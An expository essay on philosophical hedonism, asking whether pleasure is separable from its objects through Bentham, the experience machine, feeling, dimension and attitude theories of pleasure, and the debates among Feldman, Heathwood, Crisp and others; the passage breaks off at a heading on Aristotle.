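# Pleasure, its objects and hedonic adaptation

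## What hedonism says, and four ways pleasure might be separable from its objects

Hedonism about wellbeing is the view that only pleasure makes a life go better for the person living it, and only pain makes it go worse. It is one of the oldest philosophical doctrines that still have defenders. Heathwood (2013), in *Hedonism*, traces it to the Cārvāka school in India around 600 BCE and to the Greek philosopher Aristippus. Philosophical hedonists count every kind of pleasure, including the pleasure of solving a problem or helping a friend, whereas in everyday English a hedonist is someone who chases sensual enjoyment. They often think quieter pleasures are a better choice, because these last longer and don't have unpleasant after-effects such as hangovers.

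Wellbeing here means what is ultimately good for a person, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* explains, so it excludes things that are useful only as a means to something else. Medicine is good for a patient because it brings health, and a hedonist would say health is good for the patient because it brings pleasure or prevents pain. What is good for a person may also differ from what is morally good. A hedonist can call a sadist's pleasures monstrous and still hold that the sadist benefited from them. Heathwood suggests that such cases offend people's sense of justice partly because the wrongdoer benefits.

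The English philosopher Jeremy Bentham (1748–1832) gave the simplest version of hedonism. He held that a pleasure's value to the person who has it depends on its intensity and duration, so push-pin, a parlour game, is worth as much as poetry if it pleases as much. His pupil John Stuart Mill added quality to these factors and ranked the pleasures of the intellect above those of the body, though critics have long doubted whether his view still counts as hedonism. On Bentham's version, whatever a person takes pleasure in is replaceable, because anything else that gave equally intense pleasure for as long would serve that person equally well. Whether this is credible depends on whether, and in what sense, pleasure can be separated from its objects.

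### Neighbouring doctrines and rival theories

Psychological hedonism is the claim that pleasure and the avoidance of pain are all that anyone ultimately wants. Bentham also believed this, and he opened his best-known book by declaring that pain and pleasure determine both what people ought to do and what they will do. Other historical hedonists likewise argued from this claim about motives to the claim about value.

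Almost nobody accepts that argument now. As Heathwood points out, its premise looks false. Parents want their children to be happy even in the years after the parents have died, when they will get no pleasure from it. The argument also undermines itself, because getting from "people want only pleasure" to "only pleasure is good for people" requires the premise that only what a person wants for its own sake is good for that person, which is already a different theory of wellbeing. Henry Sidgwick, the last of the major nineteenth-century utilitarians, rejected psychological hedonism while holding that pleasure is the ultimate good, as Sumner (1992) notes in *Welfare, Happiness, and Pleasure*.

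Hedonistic utilitarianism is the theory that the right act is the one that produces the greatest balance of pleasure over pain for everyone it affects. It combines hedonism about wellbeing with a requirement to maximise total wellbeing, and a hedonist can reject that requirement. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hedonism* describes an imaginary town where a child's murder has set off ethnic violence and the public execution of an innocent friend would restore calm. Someone who refuses to take part, on grounds of justice, has rejected utilitarianism but can still believe that each townsperson's life goes well or badly according to the pleasure and pain in it.

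Hedonism about wellbeing has two standard rivals. On desire theories, a life goes better for someone to the extent that they get what they want. On objective list theories, certain things, such as knowledge or friendship, are good for people even apart from the pleasure they bring or the desires they satisfy. The three theories are hard to tell apart in ordinary life, since most people want friends and enjoy having them, so philosophers invent cases that separate these elements. Hedonists imagine a person who has friends, knowledge and achievements but takes no interest in them and doesn't enjoy them. It is hard to see how they benefit that person. Opponents of hedonism imagine someone who has the enjoyment without the things themselves. The most famous example is Robert Nozick's experience machine, which would give a person whatever experiences they liked best for the rest of their life,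 though none would be of real events.

### What a pleasure is about and what produces it

A more modest device than Nozick's is enough for most purposes. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Not for the Sake of Happiness (Alone)* describes a talk in which the futurist Greg Stock argued that pills simulating the joy of scientific discovery would soon replace the real thing. Yudkowsky, who writes about artificial intelligence, was in the audience. Suppose a chemist believes she has discovered a new element and is overjoyed about it. She may be right, a contaminated sample may have given her misleading readings, or she may have taken Stock's pill.

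The intentional object of the chemist's joy is what the joy is about, whether or not that thing exists. The actual cause is whatever produces the joy. When she is right, she is overjoyed about the discovery, and the discovery caused her joy by way of her instruments and beliefs, so object and cause are closely linked. When the sample is contaminated, her joy is still about having discovered an element, although nobody has discovered one, and its cause is an impurity she doesn't know about. The objects of emotions may be real or imagined, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emotion* (2018). Thomas Hobbes, the seventeenth-century philosopher, for example, took pleasure in having squared the circle, which is mathematically impossible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pleasure* (2005) uses his case to show how finely objects can be divided. Hobbes could enjoy the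 supposed geometrical fact, and he could also enjoy the fact that he had found it. As his attention moved from the mathematics to himself, the first enjoyment could shrink while the second grew.

What the chemist's joy is about depends on what else the pill does. If it also makes her believe that she has found an element, her joy has the same object as before but a chemical cause. If it only lifts her mood, the joy may have no object, or it may attach to whatever is at hand. Experimenters have produced something like this second effect by showing people a photograph of a smiling face without their being aware of it, then giving them a drink. The people liked the drink better. The face was a cause of the liking, but the object was the drink. A chemist who didn't know she had taken the pill might similarly think her coffee tasted better.

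Philosophers disagree about whether pleasure always has an object. People describe themselves as elated about nothing in particular, and the comfort of a warm bath seems to be a sensation that is not about anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hedonism* explains that those who think pleasure always has an object can answer that a euphoric mood has an indeterminate one, such as one's life in general or everything.

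In 1963 the philosopher Anthony Kenny proposed a rough test for telling object from cause. The test is whether a sentence of the form "she is overjoyed because *p*" could be true if she did not believe that *p*. On its natural reading, "She is overjoyed because she has discovered an element" could not be true unless she believed she had discovered one, so the discovery is the object. "She is overjoyed because she took a pill" could easily be true of someone who had no idea what she had swallowed, so the pill is only a cause.

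Kenny's test works in clear cases but fails in some others, as Ellis (1970) showed in *Causes and Objects of Emotions*. Ellis describes a wartime leader who broods on the incompetence of his generals and, hours later, flies into a rage at a secretary for standing about. The generals' incompetence helped to cause the rage by making him short-tempered, but the rage was directed at the secretary. Yet their incompetence explains his rage only if he believed they were incompetent, so the test would wrongly make it the object. Ellis concludes that people can only sometimes tell an emotion's cause from its object. If the joyful chemist enjoys her lunch more than usual on the day of the discovery, it is likewise unclear whether she is enjoying the lunch or enjoying the discovery while she eats.

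### The four questions

To ask whether pleasure is separable from its objects is to ask at least four things:

1. Can the same pleasure exist with another object, or with none?
2. Does a pleasure's worth depend on its object?
3. Do people want the pleasure, or the thing they take pleasure in?
4. Can anyone produce the pleasure, and keep it up, without the thing?

Hedonism about wellbeing concerns only whether a pleasure's worth depends on its object, and the answer is a flat "no" only in versions like Bentham's. Psychological hedonism is about what people want. Hedonists also disagree about what pleasure is and what can cause it, and answering one of these four questions seldom settles another.

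The mistaken chemist's joy may be worth less to her than the other chemist's joy is to him or her, even if the two feel exactly the same. The philosopher Fred Feldman has formulated versions of hedonism that imply this, because they make a pleasure's value depend partly on whether what the person is pleased about is true. Heathwood notes that some philosophers doubt whether such theories are still hedonism, but the theories are at least consistent, which is enough to show that pleasures that feel the same need not be worth the same.

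Even if pleasure cannot exist without an object, the pill might still work. Suppose that to feel pleasure is to be pleased about something. A pill that lifted the chemist's spirits and made her falsely believe she had made a discovery would then give her real joy, since her joy would be about the discovery even though it never happened. A theory that requires pleasure to have an intentional object may therefore not require that object to be real.

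Similarly, what people want can differ from what is good for them. Following Sidgwick, one can say that the chemist wants the element itself, and would be insulted by an offer of the joy alone, yet the joy is the only part of her success that is good for her. It is just as coherent to say that people want only pleasure but are wrong to think that nothing else benefits them.

Stock and Yudkowsky agreed about what a pill could do, so better chemistry would not change either one's mind. Yudkowsky granted that such pills were probably possible but said he would never take one. Stock replied that they would be so much more fun than actual research that research could not compete. Stock was assuming that the researcher wanted fun, which Yudkowsky denied. In his view, the full value of a discovery requires both a genuine discovery and a person to take joy in it.

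Even if the hedonist is right on every philosophical point, producing pleasure without its object raises practical difficulties. A reader who commented on Yudkowsky's essay doubted that the pill could work for long, because the mind would keep looking for the accomplishment and not find it. If so, the pill might produce the joy of discovery for an hour but not for a year. Hedonists have also long recognised that some people enjoy their lives most when they pursue other things for their own sakes. Even a convinced hedonist has reason to recommend that such people work in the laboratory rather than take the pill.

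### How researchers measure happiness

Whether a pleasure lasts is partly an empirical question, and researchers who study it mainly use two measures of happiness. Affect is how good or bad a person feels from moment to moment. Life satisfaction is a person's overall judgment of their life, usually given as a number on a scale, often from 0 to 10. The OECD (2025), which publishes guidelines for national statistics offices, treats the two as separate components of subjective wellbeing, alongside a third that covers people's sense of meaning and competence.

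Surveys measure life satisfaction and affect differently. Respondents answer a life-satisfaction question by reflecting on their lives, which takes a few seconds. By 2023, close to 90% of OECD countries were asking nationally representative samples such a question. Affect is harder to measure because people report it most accurately over a short period, such as the past day, and countries still ask about it in different ways.

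The measures can diverge because they draw on different things. Decades of research on self-rated happiness, reviewed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on pleasure, suggest that the ratings have two independent components. One tracks how good people feel, and the other tracks their beliefs about whether they have achieved what they want or value. In the sixth year of a tedious and anxious search, the chemist might feel worse on most days than her neighbours do and still rate her life highly because she thinks she is making progress. If a pill lifted her mood without changing her beliefs, she might feel splendid but give her life a low rating.

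Affect is much closer than life satisfaction to what a hedonist cares about. When people judge their lives as a whole, they compare them with what they hoped for, so their answers are closer to what a desire theorist would want to know. This difference is easy to miss because the word "happiness" is used for both. Mill used it to mean pleasure and the absence of pain, while psychologists often use it to mean contentment or life satisfaction. If a study finds that people are no more satisfied with their lives some years after a stroke of luck, it does not follow that they feel no better.

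Bentham's sum needs both the intensity and the duration of each pleasure, so estimating it would require recording a person's affect repeatedly over months or years. A single life-satisfaction score contains no such record. Most of the total would probably come from a person's usual mood and small departures from it, rather than from occasional peaks. The chemist's day of triumph might add little to her lifetime total and still be the first thing she thinks of whenever she answers a survey question about how her life has gone.

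## Pleasure as a feeling that different objects can cause

Bentham's sum makes sense only if the pleasure of a discovery and the pleasure of a hot bath are amounts of the same thing. The simplest way for that to be true is for pleasure to be a feeling. According to the distinctive-feeling theory, pleasant experiences are pleasant because they all contain one particular feeling, and a discovery and a bath are two ways of getting it. Objects matter only as causes of this feeling, so a pill could give the chemist the same pleasure as the discovery, whatever she believed about new elements.

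John Locke thought of pleasure in roughly this way, as a simple idea that people can learn only by having it. Heathwood compares pleasure with the sensation of red in a review of *Reasons and the Good*, a 2006 book by the philosopher Roger Crisp. Nobody can define red for someone who has never seen it, but one can point to ripe tomatoes and stop signs. To explain the feeling of pleasure, one would likewise have to point to its typical causes, such as basking in the sun or solving a tough crossword clue. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on pleasure, many philosophers, psychologists and economists of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries took something like this view for granted, and most of their twentieth-century successors gave it up.

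### Bentham's version

Bentham listed pleasures of sense, wealth, skill, power and piety, and did not claim that they were alike in every way. Moen (2012), in *The Unity and Commensurability of Pleasures and Pains*, reads him as dividing each experience into a particular quality, such as the feel of warm water, and an accompanying level of pleasure, which differs between experiences only in amount. Moen compares this to the way sunbeams, boiling water and ice cubes all move a thermometer along a single scale.

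Bentham named seven measures of a pleasure, but as Moen points out, only intensity and duration concern the pleasure itself. Certainty is how likely the pleasure is, and propinquity is how soon it will come. Fecundity is its chance of leading to more pleasure, purity is its chance of not leading to pain, and extent is the number of people who feel it. In modern notation, if h(t) is the intensity of someone's pleasure at time t, with pain counted as negative, then the value of an episode to that person is the integral of h(t) over its duration, regardless of what the person was pleased about.

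Experiences don't seem to come in two parts, however. The philosopher Stuart Rachels observes that someone who jams a finger feels one thing, a pain in the finger, rather than a neutral sensation there plus a general drop in how good they feel. The psychologist Karl Duncker similarly argued that wine and the act of drinking it cause pleasure, but the experience of drinking it is the pleasure rather than another cause of it. William Alston added that strong sensations tend to distract people from what they are doing. If pleasure were a separate sensation, a pianist who enjoyed playing more would find it harder to concentrate, but in fact it gets easier.

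Moen suggests eating chocolate while pinching a finger. If both sensations are mild, one can feel the pleasure and the pain at once, in different places, which is hard to explain if we feel only the net total of the two. He concedes that Bentham's account suits pleasures better than pains, since pleasures often seem diffuse, as if one's overall hedonic level had risen. He thinks nobody can have a pleasure in the index finger, but the pleasure of a hand massage may be a counterexample.

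Bramble (2011), in *The distinctive feeling theory of pleasure*, holds that the distinctive feeling is part of a pleasant experience, not a later effect of it. If eating a peach gave someone no pleasure at the time but caused the feeling an hour later, eating the peach would not have been pleasant. On this view, the peach is still only a cause of the pleasure, but the pleasure is part of the experience of tasting it when the taste is pleasant.

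### The heterogeneity argument

Those who deny that pleasures share a distinctive feeling usually do so because they have looked for one and can't find it. In Plato's *Philebus*, Socrates says that a fool enjoys his foolish hopes and a wise man his wisdom, and that only a fool would call these pleasures alike. Sidgwick searched his own pleasures for a common quality and found only that he apprehended them all as desirable. Feldman compared the warm, drowsy pleasure of lying on a beach with the cold, invigorating pleasure of a beer on a hot day, and concluded that they felt almost nothing alike.

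With a bath, a joke and a mathematical proof as the examples, the argument runs as follows:

1. Someone who introspects, that is, attends to their own experience, finds no felt quality common to the pleasures of the bath, the joke and the proof.
2. If pleasure were one feeling, these three experiences would share a felt quality.
3. If they shared one, introspection would find it.
4. Therefore pleasure is not one feeling.

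The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who wants to keep the feeling has to reject at least one of them.

Some people do find a common feeling when they introspect on their pleasures. Moen thinks that the taste of ice cream and the excitement of a detective story share something, perhaps a kind of positive buzz. Children don't have to learn rules for telling what is pleasant. People also rank pleasures readily. Eating bread is less pleasant than eating cookies and more pleasant than eating flour. Someone who keeps eating bread may enjoy the first four slices, be indifferent to the next two, and suffer after the seventh. It would be odd if people could rank an arbitrary collection of experiences this way. But they might be ranking how much they want each experience to be happening, rather than a feeling. Desire theorists of pleasure believe something close to this.

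### Whether introspection would find the feeling

The assumption that introspection would find a shared feeling is harder to defend. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel describes his wife remarking, as he washes the dishes, that he seems angry about it. He sincerely looks for anger in himself and finds none, but he thinks she is usually right, because she reads his face better than he introspects. Daniel Haybron, who writes about happiness, gives the example of a refrigerator with a whining bearing. After a while the owner stops hearing it. When the compressor cuts out, the owner notices the silence, a headache, and how unpleasant the last few hours have been. If people can overlook their own anger and discomfort, they can presumably also overlook a feeling shared by the pleasures of a bath and a proof.

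Pleasure may be especially easy to miss. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a long-standing idea in psychology that focusing on specific information competes with feeling good or bad, so inspecting a pleasure may make it harder to detect. It also reports that introspection has produced conflicting results. Sidgwick found no single feeling, while Gilbert Ryle, writing when behaviourism dominated psychology, denied that pleasure was an episode of experience. Psychologists who trained their subjects to introspect couldn't agree on whether pleasure has one feel, many or none. At least some of these people must have been wrong about their own experience.

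Bramble also explains why the feeling would be hard to find. On this view, it must permeate an experience at very low intensities and in many places, because it could not be a separate addition like a tingle. If one person enjoys Bach and another doesn't, tiny instances of the feeling occur throughout the first person's experience of the music and are missing from the second's. Each instance is almost imperceptible alone, and the pattern differs from one pleasure to the next, so Feldman's failure to find a likeness between the beach and the beer is roughly what one should expect. Bramble suggests that people can get some sense of the feeling from an orgasm, which involves a great deal of it at once.

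This reply is enough to block the heterogeneity argument, but it is not evidence for the feeling, because Feldman would have reported the same thing if the feeling did not exist. The reply also works better for faint pleasures than for strong ones. A mathematician who has just finished a proof after years of work may be having one of the most intense pleasures of her life, and if the feeling is obvious in an orgasm, it should be obvious to her too. Distrusting introspection also gives us less reason to rely on Moen's buzz, or on anyone else's impression that pleasures feel alike.

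Bramble's positive case rests on pleasures and pains that people have without noticing, such as the discomfort of the refrigerator's owner. Bramble's main example, in *The Role of Pleasure in Well-Being*, is a patient of the neurologist Oliver Sacks who had never thought about his sense of smell until he lost it, and then found his whole world poorer. Bramble argues that nobody can want or like a feeling they are unaware of, so those smells must have been pleasant because of how they felt. If that is right, it supports the broad idea that experiences are pleasant because of how they feel, but it gives no reason to think that the patient's pleasure in the smell of spring contained the same feeling as his pleasure in a joke.

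Another objection, made by J. N. Findlay in 1961, is that if pleasure were just a peculiar quality, like loudness or sweetness, it would be a gross accident that people seek it. One could imagine a species that was indifferent to its pleasures and wanted only to see yellow. Bramble, following Irwin Goldstein, answers that people want pleasure because they recognise, usually without thinking about it, that it is good. An ascetic who believes warm baths are worthless may know he would enjoy one and still not want it. Bramble accepts that a cat licking milk must then also have some sense that its pleasure is good, although this is a lot to attribute to a cat.

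### Loudness and colour

Another response is that pleasures can feel alike without a common ingredient. In 1930, C. D. Broad proposed that pleasantness and unpleasantness are two forms of a quality he called hedonic tone, which belongs to many kinds of experience. Hope and the smell of a rose, for example, both have a pleasant tone. Broad defined a pleasure as any mental event with a pleasant tone. He thought that listing pleasures as a separate kind of mental event was like dividing human beings into men, women and blondes.

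Shelly Kagan compared pleasantness to loudness. A symphony, falling rain and a chirping bird sound quite different, yet one can rank them by volume. Loudness is a dimension along which sounds vary, not an extra noise playing alongside the symphony. If pleasantness is a dimension of experience in the same way, a bath and a proof can feel quite different and still share it. Moen develops this into a full theory, in which pleasure and pain lie on opposite sides of one hedonic dimension. Treating pleasantness as a dimension also explains why pleasure doesn't distract the pianist, since the loudness of a sound doesn't draw attention away from the sound.

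Crisp was at first unconvinced by Kagan's comparison of pleasure with volume. In a workshop draft, *Hedonism Reconsidered* (2003), he pointed out that people can hear how loud sounds are, and would put a loud tinkling bell with a loud car horn if asked to group sounds by volume. He thought that people find no such common property in pleasant experiences when they introspect, and he explained pleasure by desire instead. Kagan's comparison therefore answers those who argue from the variety of pleasures, but answering those who have looked for the dimension itself and failed to find it also requires the reply about introspection.

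Crisp had changed his mind by the time he published *Hedonism Reconsidered* (2006). In that paper and in his book of the same year, he argues that enjoyment is a matter of how experiences feel. He agrees that enjoyable experiences share no special sensation, like sweetness or an itch. But they do all feel enjoyable, in the way that red and blue are both colours even though red isn't at all bluish and the two share no separate sensation of colouredness. Philosophers call a general property like being coloured a determinable, and the specific ways of having it, such as being red, its determinates. For Crisp, the warm feeling of sunbathing and the cold, sweet feeling of drinking lemonade are specific ways of feeling enjoyable. He thinks critics who compare the two and find no likeness have looked only at the determinates.

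Both comparisons have weak points. Bramble objects that experiences of red and blue are alike only because both are visual, whereas pleasures can come through any of the senses or through none of them. He also objects to Kagan's comparison with loudness, because a tune turned down to zero volume can no longer be heard, while someone who gets bored in the park still has the experience of sitting there after the pleasure has stopped. This seems to be a problem with choosing loudness more than with the idea that pleasure is a dimension of experience. Felt temperature is a better comparison because, like pleasure and displeasure, it runs in two directions from a neutral point, and a hand can still feel a table that feels neither warm nor cold.

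Heathwood has two objections to Crisp. First, Crisp doesn't explain what makes enjoyable feelings enjoyable. It may be a brute fact that red is a colour, but it seems reasonable to ask why sweet tastes are enjoyable and bitter ones are not. Second, the same sensation can be pleasant at one time and not at another. A professional taster may get no pleasure from her hundredth wine of the day and still classify it correctly. Heathwood argues that if pleasantness were part of the sensation, the taster would now be having a different sensation and might misclassify the wine.

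The taster is not much of a problem for a dimension view. Someone can recognise a song at a lower volume because the melody stays the same. Similarly, the taster can recognise a wine after its hedonic tone fades if its flavour stays the same. Moen explains in a similar way why most children find coffee unpleasant and many adults find it pleasant, though it seems to taste much the same to both. Heathwood's demand for an explanation is harder to meet. Moen admits that he has not said what determines an experience's tone.

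### What it takes to add pleasures up

Even if every pleasure has a place on one dimension, Bentham needs more than a ranking to add pleasures up. Suppose that a bath, a joke and a proof each please someone for a minute, and that the joke is more pleasant than the bath and the proof more pleasant than the joke. The numbers 1, 2 and 3 fit this ranking, and so do 1, 2 and 10. With the first set, the bath and the joke together are worth as much as the proof. With the second, the proof is worth more than three times as much as both together. Bentham therefore needs a scale that measures the distances between pleasures and has a neutral point where pleasure gives way to pain. The slices of bread that are neither pleasant nor unpleasant suggest that there is a neutral point, but the distances are much harder to establish.

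Franz Brentano, a nineteenth-century philosopher, thought it ridiculous to say that hearing a Beethoven symphony is exactly 127 times as pleasant as smoking a good cigar. It sounds ridiculous perhaps only because nobody can measure either pleasure. Hedonists can reply that the ratio might exist even though we can't find it by introspection, but they are then left with a sum of pleasures that they can't calculate.

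Crisp's colour comparison helps even less here, because red is not more coloured than blue. He also believes that some enjoyments can't be matched by any amount of others. He suggests that someone who has drunk lemonade and read *Pride and Prejudice* might judge that she would never enjoy the drinking as much as the novel, however long the drinking lasted. That judgement is incompatible with Bentham's formula, because even a weak pleasure of constant intensity will exceed any finite total if it lasts long enough. Heathwood thinks such a reader would really mean that the novel mattered more to her.

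Hedonists who need to add up pleasures can retreat only so far from the view that pleasure is a single feeling. In *Varieties of Hedonism* (2002), the philosopher David Sobel considers a hedonist who gives up on one sensation and counts all positive sensations as pleasures. He argues that this hedonist has lost the common unit that was supposed to make different goods comparable. Treating pleasure as a dimension of experience would restore it, since rain and birdsong have comparable volumes despite having no common ingredient. But some philosophers suspect that there are several pleasant feelings, or several hedonic tones. They would need a way to convert amounts of one into amounts of another, and introspection is unlikely to supply it. Moen's example of the chocolate and the pinched finger raises the same problem within a single moment. Bentham's gauge would give a net reading, but if the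 two tones are really separate, a hedonist has to explain how they combine.

### Whether pleasantness can occur by itself

If pleasure is a distinct feeling, it should be possible to have it on its own. Bramble thinks this may happen in euphoria, or when someone simply feels good, because he can't identify any neutral experience to which the pleasure has been added. Such states seem to him to be pure pleasurableness. But euphoria usually also comes with a sense of energy or lightness, and an orgasm has a location and a rhythm. It may be impossible to remove the pleasantness and keep these other features, but that doesn't show that the states consist only of pleasantness.

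Broad and Duncker held that pleasantness never occurs alone. Broad thought that any mental event with a hedonic tone must have other qualities too, and Duncker called pleasure by itself an essentially incomplete experience. Kagan's comparison with loudness has the same implication, since we can change a sound's volume or replace it with another sound that is just as loud, but can't have loudness without a sound. If so, pleasure is less separable from the rest of experience than Bentham supposed. A pill could not supply pleasure alone, so it would have to supply some pleasant experience or change the hedonic tone of one that the chemist was already having, such as the taste of her coffee.

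There may also be limits on which experiences can be pleasant. Broad wondered whether there could be minds that felt exactly what people feel in an acute toothache, but with a pleasant tone. Duncker believed that any kind of experience could be pleasant, but Moen doubts that the feeling of being burned could be. If Moen is right, how pleasant an experience can be depends partly on its other felt qualities, so even a perfect drug could not make every experience pleasant to any chosen degree.

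Still, on this view pleasantness requires only an experience, which need not have a real object or its usual cause. A bath might give the chemist the same pleasure as her discovery in the sense of being exactly as pleasant, which is all that matters for Bentham's purposes. But the two experiences would still be different, just as rain and a violin sound different at the same volume.

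## Pleasure as an attitude or as part of an activity

Some philosophers think nobody can explain what the chemist's joy is without mentioning what she is pleased about or what she is doing. They reject the view that pleasantness requires only an experience, which would make an object just one possible cause of a pleasant experience. Most of the modern ones gave up looking for a feeling common to all pleasures and looked instead for a common relation between people and the things they enjoy, such as being absorbed in them, being glad of them or wanting them.

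### Ryle's case against sensation

Ryle began the modern debate in the 1940s and 1950s by arguing that pleasure is not a sensation. Wolfsdorf describes three of Ryle's reasons in *Ancient and Contemporary Philosophical Conceptions of Pleasure*. First, people can like or dislike a tingle, but it makes no sense to ask whether someone likes a pleasure. Second, one can ask whether a tingle feels like an electric shock or comes in waves, but neither question makes sense about enjoying a joke. Third, a person can study a tingle closely while it lasts, but someone who turns from a joke to study her enjoyment of it stops enjoying it.

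For Ryle, to enjoy gardening is to garden wholeheartedly, without distraction. The enjoyment is a way of attending to the gardening, so it can't occur without the gardening. He compared this absorption to the way blotting paper takes up ink, and admitted that he couldn't get beyond such similes. He also considered attention a disposition, roughly a readiness to behave in certain ways, so on his view pleasure is never an event in consciousness. Philosophers argued about that claim until the mid-1970s, and according to Wolfsdorf nobody has defended it since.

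Ryle's arguments work well against the view that pleasure is a separate sensation accompanying the gardening, but less well against the view that pleasantness is a dimension of experience. Loudness is a dimension of sound that people can hear, even though it makes no sense to ask whether loudness is loud. Enjoyment may also fade under inspection because inspecting it interferes with it, rather than because there was nothing to inspect.

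Absorption is not enough for pleasure either, since people can be completely absorbed in a tax form. Terence Penelhum, who replied to Ryle in 1957, pointed out that people can direct their attention at will, whereas something they enjoy draws it without effort. But a worrying letter from the hospital also draws attention without effort, so this does not distinguish pleasure.

Penelhum later distinguished enjoying something from being pleased that something is so. A child can enjoy an ice cream without believing anything about it, but only while eating it. A chess player who is pleased that she has made the winning move must know that she made it, or think she knows, and she can go on being pleased long after the game.

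### Being pleased about something

Feldman treats being pleased about something as the basic kind of pleasure. In *Happiness and Subjective Desire Satisfaction* (2007), he gives the example of Bob, who is pleased that he will soon be at Lake Winnipesaukee. Bob's pleasure is attitudinal because, like a belief, it is an attitude toward a proposition, something that can be true or false. It has an intensity, say +8 on some scale, and Bob can have it without any pleasant sensation. In *The reduction of sensory pleasure to desire* (2006), Heathwood similarly reports being pleased that the Red Sox had won the World Series while feeling no pleasant sensations.

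Feldman then defines sensory pleasure in terms of attitudinal pleasure. A sensation is a sensory pleasure if the person who feels it is pleased, at that time, that it is occurring. The warmth of a bath is therefore a pleasure because the bather is pleased to be feeling it, not because it is pleasant in itself. If she grew bored, it would stop being a pleasure, even if it felt just as warm. A bath, a joke and a proof need not feel alike, because all they have to share is that someone takes pleasure in them.

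A review of Feldman's 2004 book *Pleasure and the Good Life* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews develops an example from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe. A woman out riding may be pleased that she is exercising without enjoying the exercise. On Feldman's definition, enjoying the exercise and being pleased that it is happening are the same attitude toward the same fact, so she would have to have the attitude and lack it at once. Feldman could reply that she thinks of the exercise in two ways, as something she is doing and as something she can report to her doctor. The reviewer finds it more natural to say that riding and thinking about riding are two activities, and that she enjoys only the thinking.

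The reviewer also asks why, if enjoying a sensation is just being pleased that it is occurring, people can't enjoy one another's sensations. A mother can be delighted that her son is feeling the warmth of his bath, but she isn't enjoying the warmth. Feldman's definition doesn't imply that she is, because it covers only a person's own sensations. Still, if mother and son have the same attitude toward the same fact, it is odd that their pleasures are so different. *The Nature of Pleasure* (2007), a critique of Feldman, makes the more basic complaint that it is implausible that pleasure need not feel like anything. It recommends treating pleasure as an attitude that has a feel of its own.

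### Wanting a sensation while having it

Sidgwick found that all his pleasures seemed desirable, in the sense of worth wanting. He is often grouped with philosophers who explain pleasure by desire, but their accounts require only the wanting, without the judgement of worth.

In Heathwood's precise version, a sensation S is a sensory pleasure at time t if and only if S is occurring at t and the person feeling it wants, at t and for its own sake, this very sensation to be occurring. The person must want the sensation for its own sake because someone who cleans a cut with rubbing alcohol may want to feel the sting as a sign that the alcohol is working, yet the sting is not pleasant. The desire must also be present along with the sensation. A man who loved Froot Loops, a sugary cereal, as a child might want that taste again for its own sake, get exactly that taste, and find it much too sweet.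 Finally, the desire must be about the very sensation the person is having, because someone could be smelling roses without realising it while wishing that he could smell roses.

One attraction of this definition is that it explains why pleasantness and unpleasantness are opposites. Middle C on a piano and F sharp on a banjo feel different, but neither is the opposite of the other, and it is unclear how any two feelings could be opposites. Wanting to have a sensation and wanting not to have it are opposites, and both vary in strength on a single scale, as Bentham needed. Heathwood speaks of unpleasantness rather than pain because an itch or nausea can be very unpleasant without hurting. A torturer who used only itchy jumpers and rotten food would still make her victims' lives worse, so hedonists who say that pain is bad for people presumably mean unpleasantness too.

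Aquinas, and later Kenny and Sumner, held that people can't want what they already have. Heathwood answers with a man who has left his dirty car out in the rain and truthfully says he wants it right where it is. Heathwood counts any way of being in favour of something as wanting it, which answers the objection but makes the theory harder to test. Feldman imagines a scientist who makes himself dizzy for his research, loses interest in the research, and keeps spinning because he has come to want the dizziness for itself. Feldman thinks the dizziness might still not be pleasant. Heathwood replies that if the man is in favour of the feeling for its own sake, he likes it and therefore finds it pleasant. He thinks people who doubt this make the same mistake his mother, who can't stand spicy food, would make if she insisted that his vindaloo couldn't be giving him pleasure. Heathwood may be right,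 but his notion of wanting is so broad that he may already have assumed it includes liking.

Heathwood also has to say that the taste of a beer is pleasant because people want it, though it seems natural to say that they want it because it is pleasant. He can partly accommodate the natural view. Before ordering, someone may want the beer because she expects to find the taste pleasant, which for Heathwood means that she expects to want the taste once she has it. But on his theory, while she is drinking, her wanting the taste makes it pleasant, and he accepts this counterintuitive result in order to explain what pleasantness is. Carruthers, in *Pleasure and Desire*, thinks that pleasure explains desire instead, because to desire something is to represent it with some pleasure built into the representation.

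### Finished tasks and disappointing beers

Carruthers also points out that people often take pleasure in finishing an onerous task, and rarely want to continue it or start another. This is a good objection to the philosopher Richard Brandt, who held that an experience is pleasant if it makes the person want it to go on. It doesn't refute Heathwood, because someone who has just sent off her tax return wants it to be finished, even though she doesn't want to do more of it. Feldman can say that she is pleased that it is finished, even if she didn't enjoy doing it.

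Her pleasure isn't mainly a sensation, so Heathwood needs a wider theory to cover it. *Desire Satisfactionism and Hedonism* proposes that pleasure is the subjective satisfaction of desire. Roughly, someone is pleased that a thing is so if she wants it to be so and believes that it is. Wayne Davis had published a similar theory of momentary happiness in 1981. For every proposition P that a person is thinking, Davis multiplied how strongly she believes it, b(P), by how much she wants it to be true, d(P). Belief runs from −1 to +1, and desire has no limits. Her happiness at that moment is the sum of these products, h = Σ b(P)d(P). If she is thinking only that she is healthy, that she is wealthy and that she is wise, and she is certain of each and wants each to degree 10, her happiness is 30.

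Feldman's counterexamples to Davis are also a problem for Heathwood's wider theory. Lois, who is looking at a dinosaur skeleton in a museum, overhears someone say how horrible it would be to be eaten by a dinosaur. She wants not to be eaten by one and is certain that she won't be, but the thought gives her no pleasure. A depressed graduate student, whom Feldman calls Glum, becomes convinced in therapy that he will get the job he badly wants, but feels as miserable as before. A desire theorist could say that Glum no longer wants the job as much as he thinks he does, but it is hard to believe this of everyone who is too depressed to enjoy good news. Feldman says that Lois and Glum take no pleasure in these facts. This is surely true, but it shows how little his theory explains about what being pleased consists in.

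Feldman also describes a man who searches for years for a beer he once loved. When he finds it, it tastes the same, but he no longer enjoys it. Heathwood can treat this like the Froot Loops case and say that the man wanted a taste of that kind but doesn't want this particular taste once he has it. Compulsions are harder for Heathwood to explain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that someone may intensely want to keep scratching an itch, and be scratching it, without any pleasure. Perhaps such people want only relief, not the sensation for its own sake. That is plausible for itches, but less obviously true of an addict who still craves a drug that stopped pleasing him long ago.

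### Aristotle on activity

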